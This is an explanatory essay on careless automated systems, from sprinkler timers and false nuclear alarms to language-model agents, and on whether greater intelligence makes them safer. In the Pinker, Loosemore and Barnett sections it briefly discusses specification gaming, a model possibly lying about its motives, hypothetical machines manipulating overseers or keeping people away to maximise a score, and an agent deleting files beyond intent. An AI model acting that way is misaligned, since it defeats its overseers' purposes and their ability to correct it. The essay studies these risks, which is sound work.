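# Careless automated systems as a present danger, and whether more intelligence makes them safer

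## What a careless automated system is

An automated system is a machine or program that acts on the world without a person approving each act. A lawn sprinkler on a clock timer is a simple example. The owner enters a schedule once, say twenty minutes at six every morning, and the timer then opens the valve at six each day, even in a downpour. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns homeowners about this in *Is Your Watering Under Control?* (2018), a brochure on garden irrigation, and recommends a sensor that turns the system off in wet weather. A timer that waters a flooded lawn is working as specified. A specification is the statement, in words, code or a score, of what a system is to do. The owner wanted healthy grass, but the timer's specification includes only when to water and for how long.

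A careless system is an automated system that does not check whether its makers' assumptions hold or what else its actions affect. "Careless" describes the system's design, not its attitude. The sprinkler is careless in both ways because it cannot detect rain or the water running off across the pavement. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. Its programmers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a real house holds too many fragile things for anyone to list. Such failures rarely involve malice. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight.

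Automated systems now also trade shares, assess benefit claims and drive cars, and people who worry about them disagree about how to make them safer. Some think the danger comes from machines that are too stupid for their jobs, so smarter machines would be safer. Others expect more intelligence to remove some failures but introduce worse ones. Still others think safety depends mostly on how people arrange the whole system around the machine.

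### Three faults

Engineers had a vocabulary for this well before the current argument about AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of committee work begun in 1980, defines failure in terms of a system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. The written specification only describes that function, and can describe it badly. So a system can fail either by departing from its specification or by following a bad one exactly.

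A coding fault occurs when the code departs from the specification. Suppose the owner enters twenty minutes and an error in the timer's program holds the valve open for two hundred. Anyone who compares the schedule with the water meter will find the discrepancy, and ordinary testing catches this sort of fault.

Watering in the rain is a specification failure, meaning harm that arises because the specification omits or misstates something its makers wanted. The code follows the schedule exactly, but the schedule doesn't account for the weather. Avižienis and colleagues list other faults in specifications, including misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typing mistakes. They also point out that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may then dispute whether it was a failure at all. Testing helps much less with these failures,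 because a test that compares behaviour with the specification will pass the sprinkler every time.

Misplaced use means running a system with a sound specification in a situation the specification wasn't written for. Suppose an installer works out a good schedule for a warm, dry town, and the owner then moves to a place with hard winters and keeps using the timer with the same schedule. The schedule was right for the first town, but in a cold climate the owner should drain the pipes and shut the system down before they freeze. Programs that learn from examples have the same problem, which Williams and Yampolskiy give as the reason some reach good accuracy on curated data and then fail in the real world.

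The border between a specification failure and misplaced use is not sharp. Avižienis and colleagues expect a full specification to describe the environment in which the system will operate, and they count a gap in that description as a fault, so some misplaced uses would also be specification failures. The distinction is still useful because the maker must repair a specification that omits the weather, while the buyer has to notice when a good timer is wrong for the local climate.

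Any of these faults can sit in a system for years without effect. Engineers call a fault dormant until some input activates it. For the timer, that input is rain, so a dry summer without a mishap is poor evidence that the timer has no fault.

### Capability and the right goal

Capability is how well a system does the tasks people give it, and how many kinds of task it can do. It is the nearest measurable thing to "intelligence" in a machine. It does not measure whether a task, as written, is what anyone wanted done.

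IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* bases its case on this difference. People usually build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue, but they cannot specify that objective completely and correctly. A more capable machine then achieves the wrong thing more fully. The article's example is the social-media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by manipulating what its users prefer. How much damage those algorithms have done is open to argument, but the reasoning does not depend on that example.

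Garden irrigation is a small-scale test of whether more intelligence helps, because shops sell smarter controllers. Some adjust the watering schedule using local weather data, and others measure soil moisture. According to EPA's *WaterSense Labeled Controllers*, replacing a clock timer with a certified model can save an average home up to 15,000 gallons of water a year. But in a study reported by UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, weather-sensing controllers did not guarantee water savings or even acceptable plants, and asking the owner for more technical set-up information did not necessarily make the schedule more accurate. In a large field evaluation by the Municipal Water District of Orange County, water use did not change at most sites with a smart controller.

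These findings are compatible because EPA's figure is a maximum that assumes proper installation, programming and maintenance. A controller may calculate correctly from its settings and still overwater a garden if the owner described the garden wrongly during setup.

The rain sensor, by contrast, is a switch that adds almost nothing to what the timer can do. Yet it removes the most obvious carelessness, because it checks the one assumption that keeps failing. So a system can gain either care or capability without gaining the other. Much of the disagreement is about a separate question, whether a sufficiently capable machine would fill in the missing parts of its specification unaided.

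### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) separated capability from purpose. He disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and must therefore stay under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program, one of the most impressive learning programs of the time. It scored possible moves by weighting features of the board, and between games it reviewed the record of past play and adjusted the weights towards those associated with winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

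His warning has two parts, and the first concerns purpose. He said that people who start a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. The points are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

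The other part concerns speed, and the machine does not have to be clever. If it is faster than its overseers, it can finish the job before they understand what it is doing, and even sound criticism comes too late. Wiener compared the overseers to a driver who sees the danger and reaches for the brake only after the car has hit the wall.

The bottle factory fits this second part less well than it seems to, since six months is plenty of time in which to stop a production line. What the owner lacks is information. Wiener saw this and used a medical comparison: a patient with ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and still be unable to stand, because no signal tells him where his limbs are. An off switch is equally useless to someone who does not know that the moment has come to press it. Williams and Yampolskiy later broke the problem into four things that decide whether people step in before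 an accident:

- the delay between the machine's output and its effect
- how much of the system's state people can observe
- how often and how closely they look
- whether they can correct the trouble once they have found it

They add that operators pay less attention as automation increases, so a machine that rarely fails can make them less likely to catch its failures.

Wiener did not think intelligence would solve these problems. He wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He expected the danger of machines dominating people to grow as the machines improved. His evidence for that forecast was thin. Apart from the checkers program, which beat its author but harmed nobody, he relied on imagined cases and on stories such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". He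 had a much stronger case for his conditional claim that if a machine's purpose is wrong and nobody can intervene in time, the harm will continue. That applies to a lawn sprinkler running while the family is on holiday as well as to more intelligent systems.

### How much harm to expect

How often a system fails is only part of what makes it dangerous. A rough estimate of the total needs three quantities:

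expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure

If people use a program 1,000 times and it fails in 1% of uses, doing $1,000 of damage each time, it will fail about ten times and cost $10,000. Suppose its successor fails in only 0.1% of uses, and people therefore use it 100,000 times and trust it with decisions where a mistake costs $50,000. The successor will fail about 100 times and cost $5 million, which is 500 times as much. To bring the total back to $10,000, its makers would have to cut the failure rate to one in 500,000.

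A system's exposure combines the first and last quantities, which are how often people use it and how much they allow it to affect. Sprinklers show how trivial failures can add up over many uses. EPA (2021) counts more than 28 million American homes with in-ground sprinkler systems, most of them run by some kind of clock, and estimates that certified controllers in every home with an automatic system could save up to $4.5 billion in water costs a year. That is about $160 a household, which many owners would never notice.

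The harm per failure is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest setting an upper limit by imagining that an enemy has taken over the component and asking how much damage he could do with it. The answer still depends heavily on judgement. For the part that controls cooling in a nuclear plant, one analyst may assume that a backup system limits the loss to a day's output. Another may assume that the backup fails too and the core is lost, and a third that the containment also fails and the accident harms millions of people.

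The formula gives an average, so it doesn't distinguish failures that happen one at a time from failures that happen together. Copies of one program share one specification, so a single wet morning can make every clock timer in a city fail at once. The formula also counts only harm. If the second program in the example did $50 million worth of useful work, or replaced clerks who made more mistakes than it did, its owners were right to use it. The arithmetic supports only the claim that a fall in the failure rate is not enough to show that a system has become less dangerous.

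### Two claims

People who say that stupid machines are the real danger often fail to distinguish the claim that careless systems are the danger we face now from the claim that more capability would reduce that danger.

A passage relayed by OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) calls mediocre programs the "clear and present danger, if not the greatest long-term danger", and says a machine need not be superintelligent to do a lot of damage if people give it enough power. The writer cites stock-market crashes in which minor bugs destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes. The writer does not offer smarter software as the remedy, and next worries about software that people put in charge of cars because it is nearly perfect.

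Someone who takes this view might want rain sensors, spending limits and human supervision, and not care how intelligent the machine is. One can also consistently believe the reverse, that smarter systems would be less careless but that carelessness is a small problem compared with deliberate misuse.

The two claims also require different evidence. The first requires a record of the harm automated systems do today. The second requires a comparison between more and less capable systems doing the same work with the same permissions, and an account of how owners respond to the improvement. If a new model halves the failure rate and its owner then uses it three times as often for the same kind of work, expected harm rises by half.

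## The case that unintelligent machines are the present danger

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk had recently compared AI development to "summoning the demon". Several people who knew the field replied that stupid machines were the ones to worry about. One of them was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also ran an AI start-up. He wrote the essay that OODA Loop relayed for the Wall Street Journal that same month, as Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) noted.

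Marcus granted that Hawking and Musk had a point but thought the threat they feared was many decades off. For the nearer term, he suggested laws on the use of automated systems in specific, risky applications. He also suggested funding research on program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. Verification would catch coding faults but not specification failures.

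### Bundy's argument

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made the most systematic case for this position in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), a short opinion piece for the magazine of a professional computing society. His argument has four steps.

Bundy began by arguing that there are many kinds of intelligence, so a machine can be far ahead of people in one and have none of another. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale, like IQ, which is how people who expect machines to overtake humanity tend to picture it, with each animal species at some point on the scale and AI climbing past them.

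The record of AI up to then supported Bundy's second step, that AI systems are expert in narrow areas and useless elsewhere. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, the self-driving car that won a robot race in 2007, could only drive. Bundy said the same of Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and of the Go program AlphaGo.

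Third, people miss this narrowness. A human who plays Go at world level is usually clever in other ways too, so people assume the machine is as well. The roboticist Alan Winfield described a similar habit in Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence*, where people see something moving and attribute intentions to it.

Finally, people who overrate a system use it outside its range. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover. This fault is misplaced use, and Bundy explains why buyers keep committing it. His evidence for this step is weaker than for the second. His only examples are the hypothetical medical program and a self-driving car that crashed in a situation nobody had anticipated, and he does not measure how much people overrate machines.

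Bundy proposes giving AI systems a model of their own scope and limits. A system could then recognise when it was outside those limits and warn users that it needed help or should not be used there at all. He would make designers responsible for providing such warnings. He also wants better verification, and systems that explain their reasoning in terms users can follow. These measures would fix only half of a system's carelessness, because it would still not check what else its actions affect.

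### Dumb machines and nuclear weapons

Bundy thought that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity, unless people let them unleash weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system would have only seconds to act, so no human could approve the shot. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that it would most likely react to a false alarm and start the war it was supposed to prevent. The United States turned the plan into a more modest programme, so their prediction was never tested.

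He cited as precedents missile-warning systems that had reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese. The moonrise incident is well documented. On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack, with 99.9% certainty according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar's signals were bouncing off the rising moon, which its designers had not considered. Accounts differ on how calm the officers were. A missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the officers needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false, according to Thompson's Cold War article *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*.

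The story about the geese is more doubtful. Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, describes it as part of the lore of the nuclear age. In his version, a radar line in the 1950s misidentified the geese as Soviet bombers, so no missile-warning system was involved. His story about swans is more reliable. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, someone reported a flock of swans on radar over Turkey as unidentified jets. Three other misleading reports arrived the same night, and an American general reportedly feared that together they might set off NATO's plan for all-out nuclear strikes.

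Other false alarms came from misdirected test data and broken hardware, not from a machine misreading the world. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes two at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. In November 1979 test software that simulated an attack somehow fed into the live warning displays. The president's national security adviser, woken at three in the morning, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed, as it could have in a more intelligent computer, and the warning computer reported 2 missiles, then 200, instead of zero.

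Bundy rightly credits the human in the loop with preventing a response to these alarms, but the humans also needed something independent to check the warning against. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* counts four alarms outside the Cuban missile crisis, and in three of them people decided not to respond when sensors in space showed no launch.

Bracken reports that NORAD and other commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982. He considers war from a single failure in peacetime very unlikely, but he worries about several errors occurring together in a crisis, when forces are on alert and commanders have removed some of the usual checks. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence that the commands would handle errors safely in a crisis.

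The Thule alarm also raises a problem for Bundy's remedy. The radar's warning did come with an estimate of its own reliability, 99.9%. Such an estimate can only cover possibilities the designers allowed for, and Thule's designers had not allowed for the moon. Thompson added that simulated tests will not reveal this kind of specification failure, because engineers build the simulation from the same specification. A company whose billing program demands £0.00 can apologise and change the rule, but nobody can reverse a missile launch. Thompson concluded that automated systems should never make such decisions without human supervision.

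Thompson was writing about expert systems, which are programs made of rules that people extract from human specialists. Programs that learn from examples do not need anyone to list every situation in advance. This is only a small improvement for nuclear war because, as Wiener had pointed out, there are not enough real wars to learn from.

The Soviet Union came closer than the United States to Bundy's exception. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the country's leaders. According to the National Security Archive, the process still involved a few officers in a bunker.

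*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* treats weapons as the main case. It holds that computers will never match the whole of the human mind, but accepts that AI may threaten humanity's existence. Badly designed autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other and escalate a confrontation to catastrophe. Bundy takes the same view of the machines. An ordinary error becomes a danger to everyone because of how much people have allowed the machine to affect.

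### Carr and Domingos

In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and society, blamed a different weakness, the mindlessness of computers. He thought mindlessness was a large part of their usefulness, because they calculate without fatigue, distraction or doubt, but that it became dangerous when people used them to replace human judgement. A mindless machine cannot question its own actions or understand its context, so it will keep following a bad instruction until someone stops it. His main example was the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software ran for forty-five minutes in 2012 and nearly bankrupted the firm.

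Carr shared Wiener's worry about speed. He added that most people affected by programs cannot see the code or the intentions behind it. He compared this with the nineteenth century, when factories and railways outgrew people's ability to monitor them, causing train crashes and mismatches between supply and demand. Automated data processing eventually solved that problem. Carr argued that data processing has now outgrown people's ability to monitor it too.

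Also in 2015, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave this side of the debate its best-known line when he said the problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". By "taken over" he meant, jokingly, that people are already widely exposed to these systems. His department reported the remark in UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, and a longer version appears in his book *The Master Algorithm*.

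Bundy, Carr and Domingos disagree about the cause of the danger. Bundy blames users' misunderstanding of the machine, so he would be content with a stupid machine that people understood. Carr's concern would remain, because understanding a trading program's limits does not help much if the losses pile up before anyone can act. Carr also includes harm that programmers intend, such as secret manipulation of what people see online, and a machine that does this well is working as intended. Domingos blames the lack of intelligence itself and expects more intelligence to fix the problem. That would not address Carr's concern, because a smarter program is not necessarily slower or easier to inspect.

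In the Popular Science article, the law professor Ryan Calo attributed the near-term risk to autonomy and said intelligence had nothing to do with it. He imagined an algorithm that denied people loans because they used a mostly African-American social network, though nobody had meant to discriminate. Calo feared a future with "a lot of victims without perpetrators", which would be a problem because courts usually compensate victims by finding someone at fault.

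### Does a present danger rule out a later one?

Bundy claimed that worrying about smart machines "distracts us from the real and present threat" of dumb ones. That could be true if attention is scarce. But the harm that dumb machines do today is not evidence of what capable machines will do later, and several writers on his side accepted this. Marcus thought the greater danger was decades away but did not dismiss it, and Domingos and his colleague Dan Weld agreed that a machine with general intelligence would need safeguards.

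MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied to another sceptic, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, that pointing to a long-term risk does not mean claiming that it is imminent. It added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison shows that a distant risk can deserve attention, but how much it deserves depends on how likely it is, and Bundy and his critics disagreed strongly about that.

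The distraction claim is easier to test because it implies a prediction about people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied 10,800 people and found that they stayed concerned about present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. They consistently prioritized bias, misinformation and job losses over the end of the world. In a University of Zurich summary, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. The result counts against Bundy's claim as a description of public opinion, but it does not settle whether the two worries compete for research money or legislators' time, where a gain for one may well be a loss for the other.

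### What became of narrow AI

The magazine printed two readers' replies to Bundy. In one, Myriam Abramson objected that four famous systems were a poor sample of the field. She cited machines that had recently come close to human performance at recognising images and speech, and a game-playing program that could both see the board and move the pieces. She called it a "false premise" that smart machines are harmless because a few well-known ones are narrow. Bundy answered that general intelligence still looked distant and that she was extrapolating from success in a narrow area, which he had warned against.

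The other reader, Smith, accepted most of Bundy's points but thought that computer science might be a single conceptual breakthrough away from general intelligence. He argued that the computing power, sensors and algorithms already existed and would come together quickly after the breakthrough. He said that studying the consequences was not premature, though he did not claim to know when the breakthrough would come.

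Later developments have favoured the readers' view over Bundy's. His warning about extrapolation was sensible, but he was extrapolating too when he expected the latest cycle of AI hype to disappoint like the many others he had lived through. By late 2026 the leading AI models no longer fit his second step. One general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract, discuss a patient's symptoms and work through mathematics problems without being rebuilt between tasks. Whether such a model is generally intelligent depends on the definition, but it is plainly not limited to one task, as Deep Blue was.

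Bundy's weaker prediction has held up better. He expected the areas of competence to widen and the "areas of dumbness" to shrink without disappearing. Current models are still uneven and can fail at a simple task shortly after completing a hard one. Sceptics also still question whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Marcus urged caution about the rapid adoption of AI but said its existential threats might currently be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023). In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes two publications' predictions that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He examines each step of their reasoning, from an intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment.

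Losing the narrowness premise most weakens the reassuring half of Bundy's case, the claim that smart machines are too remote to worry about. The danger of over-trust does not depend on that premise. People can overrate any system with uneven competence if they cannot see where its competence ends, and breadth may make those limits harder to see. Nobody could ask Deep Blue about a rash, but a chatbot will answer, and its answer may read just as smoothly when it is wrong.

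In the other direction, a model that is right more often deserves more trust. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still considered over-trust the most dangerous aspect of AI. In a New York Times article excerpted in Grunberg's *Smart*, she warned that people would give AI systems too much autonomy without being fully aware of their limitations. Hers was an expert's judgement, like Bundy's and Winfield's. Measuring over-trust would require comparing how far people rely on a system for each task with how often it is right.

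## The case that more intelligence makes machines safer

In a June 2023 article for the Portuguese weekly Expresso, Domingos concluded that the remedy for harm done by stupid machines is to make them cleverer. The headline translates roughly as "The biggest risk of artificial intelligence is not having enough of it". The blog post *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence* quotes part of the article in English. Domingos knew of no case in which AI had done damage by being too intelligent, but he thought the damage from AI with too little intelligence was "immeasurable".

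The first half of that is weak evidence, because by Domingos's own standard hardly any intelligent machines existed. *Pedro Domingos*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he considered even GPT-4 stupid. GPT-4 was OpenAI's new language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text and writes replies to what people type. Domingos thought people mistook it for clever because a human who had read the entire web would be clever.

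Whether more intelligence makes an automated system safer depends on what a smarter system would have done in the same situation. A highly intelligent sprinkler controller without a rain sensor or weather data would still water the lawn in a downpour. Intelligence should help more with another worry that UW CSE mentioned in 2015, that computers might misinterpret people's directions.

### Pinker on brilliant machines that blunder

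In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave a reason to expect the remedy to work. He was answering stories like Wiener's, in which a machine pursues a goal literally and ruins everything else. One machine, meant to maintain the water level behind a dam, floods a town. Another, meant to make people happy, puts them all on dopamine drips.

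Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. They require a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet too dim to understand a plain request. They also require engineers who can build such a machine but are foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. He argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of what intelligence means, rather than an extra feature that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of working out from context what a speaker intends.

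A human dam operator who drowned a town to keep the gauge steady would be bad at the job, and on Pinker's view so would a machine that did the same. This challenges the idea that capability and having the right goal are separate. The challenge is strongest when the specification is a request in ordinary language, because doing what someone asked includes understanding the request. It is weaker when the specification is a score. Wiener's checkers program, for example, had to win a game and had no speaker whose meaning it could interpret.

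To rebut the fear that clever machines will try to dominate people, Pinker also says that goals are separate from intelligence, which creates a difficulty for his own argument. A machine can only balance the goals it has. If engineers give the dam controller only a goal for the water level, then on Pinker's own account more intelligence will not make it protect the town. His argument therefore works only for machines that already aim at what the speaker intends. Critics reply that understanding a wish differs from acting on it.

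### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, looked for a contradiction within the machine itself. The nanny of the title is a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure, an example he took from an article by Gary Marcus. Bill Hibbard had made the basic objection in 2006, when he discussed an imagined AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because it learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people. He objected that such an AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

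Loosemore concluded that the stories assume a machine that reasons logically from explicit goal statements and picks the plan with the highest score. Once it has worked out that drips maximise pleasure, it does not reconsider, even if its programmers protest. He called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

A highly intelligent machine would know that the doctrine is false. It would know that abstract concepts like happiness have imprecise boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its conclusions can depend on where it has to stop searching. If the people who set its goal all objected to its plan, a mistake in its reasoning would be an obvious explanation. Loosemore thought that no coherent intelligence could know all this and carry out the plan anyway.

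Loosemore preferred a design in which many weak constraints together determine an answer, so that no single statement of the goal can ruin everything. He argued that about seven billion humans already work this way, and that there were no working examples of a purely logical general intelligence. He also wanted the machine to check its plans with the programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, had objected that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore answered that a machine required to check its plans would have to ask before rewiring anyone.

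Loosemore's boldest claim was that even a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In a version for an online forum, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he softened this to "(probably) safer". A commenter on his essay replied that the nanny was only an illustration, and that people can guard against any one disaster they have thought of but cannot think of them all. The commenter granted that this did not fully answer Loosemore, who claimed that certain designs tend to be careful in general.

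The point about design has held up better than the one about self-repair. Today's language models look more like Loosemore's preferred design than his logical machine, because billions of numbers jointly produce each word and no line of code states a goal in full. As for self-repair, a machine that distrusts its own reasoning has reason to check it, but it will check it against the programmers' intentions only if it already gives them weight.

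The seven billion humans are also questionable evidence. Pinker says that evolution gave people their urge to dominate, so nobody should expect it in every intelligent system. Evolution may have given people their restraint too, and if so, the same reasoning applies to it.

### One vague instruction

The practical case is easier to judge with an ordinary request than with a request for universal happiness. Suppose the manager of a small firm says, "The shared drive is nearly full. Clear out the old files." A programmer can turn this into a fixed script that finds every file nobody has changed for two years and deletes it. The script needs only the files' dates and permission to delete them. It will run without errors and delete the office lease, which nobody has changed since it was signed.

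Now suppose the manager gives the same sentence to an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. A current language model can do this kind of work, and its capability could prevent the failure in four ways.

A more intelligent model can supply conditions that a manager leaves out of a request to delete files. It was trained on plenty of text about offices, so it can infer that firms keep leases and tax records and that the purpose of the request is to free up space. It might start with duplicate videos. To do this, the model needs general knowledge and has to treat the purpose as part of the request. General knowledge won't help if the missing condition is private, such as a promise to a client to keep some old drafts.

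A more intelligent agent can also notice when something is abnormal. For example, a technician may have moved everything to a new disk three years ago, giving thousands of files the same date. A script that deletes old files would delete nearly all of them, including some that people open every day. An agent that knows what a normal drive looks like, and lists the files before deleting anything, may realise that thousands of identical dates cannot show the files' real ages.

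The third way is to foresee side effects. The firm's billing program might read its prices from a file that nobody has edited since 2022. Before deleting the file, the agent can search the firm's programs for any mention of it. This requires some understanding of how programs depend on one another and permission to read them. If the billing program runs on an accountant's computer across town, the agent may not find the connection.

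Finally, the agent can ask or stop. It can send the manager a list of doubtful files and delete none of them until she answers. To do this well, it must estimate its own uncertainty fairly accurately, and someone must be available to reply. Its makers must also have trained it to accept a delay even when finishing the job would look more impressive. An agent that asks about every file is useless, so much of the skill is in choosing which files to ask about.

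A capable model could take all four steps, but nothing guarantees that it will. Filling gaps also creates a new way to fail, because the agent may guess a condition that the manager never wanted. She can read the script's two steps and know what it will delete, but the agent's choices are harder to predict. The programmer could also easily make mistakes reversible without adding any intelligence, by having the script move old files to a holding folder for a month. Someone could then recover the lease if they noticed it was gone within the month. The agent has the advantage where nobody can list the exceptions in advance and a mistake would do damage before anyone noticed.

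### Barnett's argument from language models

People at MIRI had long warned that it would be hard to tell a machine what people value. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for his mother to get further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie granting the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares described how Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room when Mickey wants it to fill a cauldron, and called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

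Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought GPT-4 should make them more optimistic. His argument separates three problems:

- getting an AI to understand what people value
- getting a usable statement of those values, so that people can see how the AI would rate any outcome
- getting an AI to pursue them

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never considered the first problem the hard one. His claim was about the second. When asked which outcomes are good or bad, GPT-4 answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person, in text that anyone can read. It also generally does what users mean, even when that differs from what they literally said. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

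He did not claim to have solved the third problem. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he acknowledged that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, but thought it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations, as a person's would. He added that this did not immediately show that it would be easy to align machines smarter than humans, or get them to act as people intend.

A year later Barnett restated his main point more simply. He said that around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected a general system to pursue a subtly wrong goal to its extreme, and that language models don't usually behave that way. This version is directly relevant to ordinary software. But Barnett was generalising from the experience of using these models, and he gave no count of how often they misread a request.

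The replies to Barnett's post mostly concern machines far more capable than GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. One commenter pointed out that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask what is good would be as short as an instruction to ask GPT-4, yet nobody thinks the first instruction would make a powerful machine safe. Another answered that the stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model can be part of the machine that makes the decision.

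Soares doubted that ordinary people's judgements, or GPT-4's, were in a form that a superintelligent machine could safely maximise. A defender of the cauldron example made the related point that a machine that maximises something can take even a small task too far. If its score is the probability that the cauldron is full, it can always gain a little by adding more water or keeping people away. The defender said nobody had supposed that the broom misunderstood the word "fill", and acknowledged that engineers already train systems to do small tasks without such excesses. MIRI's side would expect this training to stop working once machines make plans that people cannot supervise.

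*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* avoids part of this dispute by arguing that the aim should be a system that follows instructions safely. This aim leaves more room for error than trying to give a machine a perfect account of human values. Most importantly, the system has to reject the options in which it would go rogue. An office agent, for instance, would not need a complete account of human values to leave the lease alone.

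A further argument was that a model might become more knowledgeable without behaving better. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they make a model worse at many tasks, but a model that is indifferent to human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics. Another commenter objected that trainers decide what to reward, so they can penalise bad conduct as readily as factual mistakes. This is true, but they can only penalise the bad conduct they recognise.

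### Learning from accidents

Pinker's second reason has the same limit. He expects engineers to build AI as they build other technology, in small steps, testing it before use and correcting it afterwards. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers lowered them by studying accident statistics and changing rules and designs.

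That remarkable record shows that people can make dangerous technology much safer, which is a different claim from saying that intelligence makes it safer. Most of the improvement did not come from machines becoming more intelligent. A guard over a saw blade, for example, makes the saw safer without making it more intelligent.

The method also depends on people seeing the errors. A car crash is obvious, but a person whose loan application a program wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake, and then it isn't counted. Rare errors are also hard to find in advance. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Over ten million uses, it would fail about 100 times.

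Those failures may be tolerable if each one is small and reversible, like a deleted file that the manager can restore from a backup, because engineers can learn from the first few and prevent the rest. They can't rely on learning this way from missile launches, which can't be undone. Pinker advises against building an all-powerful machine that nobody could tamper with or switch off. That is good advice, provided the builders can tell beforehand that a machine will be like that.

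### What to expect if the view is right

If this view is right, a stronger system should cause fewer specification failures than a weaker one given the same job, instructions and permissions. The improvement should be greatest when the instructions omit a condition that is common knowledge, such as not flooding towns, and smallest when they omit one that only the owner knows. The stronger system should also be better at judging when to ask. Crash records for successive versions of self-driving software are one place to look for such an improvement.

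One result that would count against the view is a rise in specification gaming, which means scoring well on a proxy in ways the makers did not intend. If stronger systems did this more often in the same job, they would be using their extra capability to raise the score at the expense of what people wanted.

The prediction applies only while the agent's job stays the same. If the agent clears the shared drive without losing anything important, the manager may well put it in charge of the firm's payments next.

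## The case that intelligence helps at first and harms later

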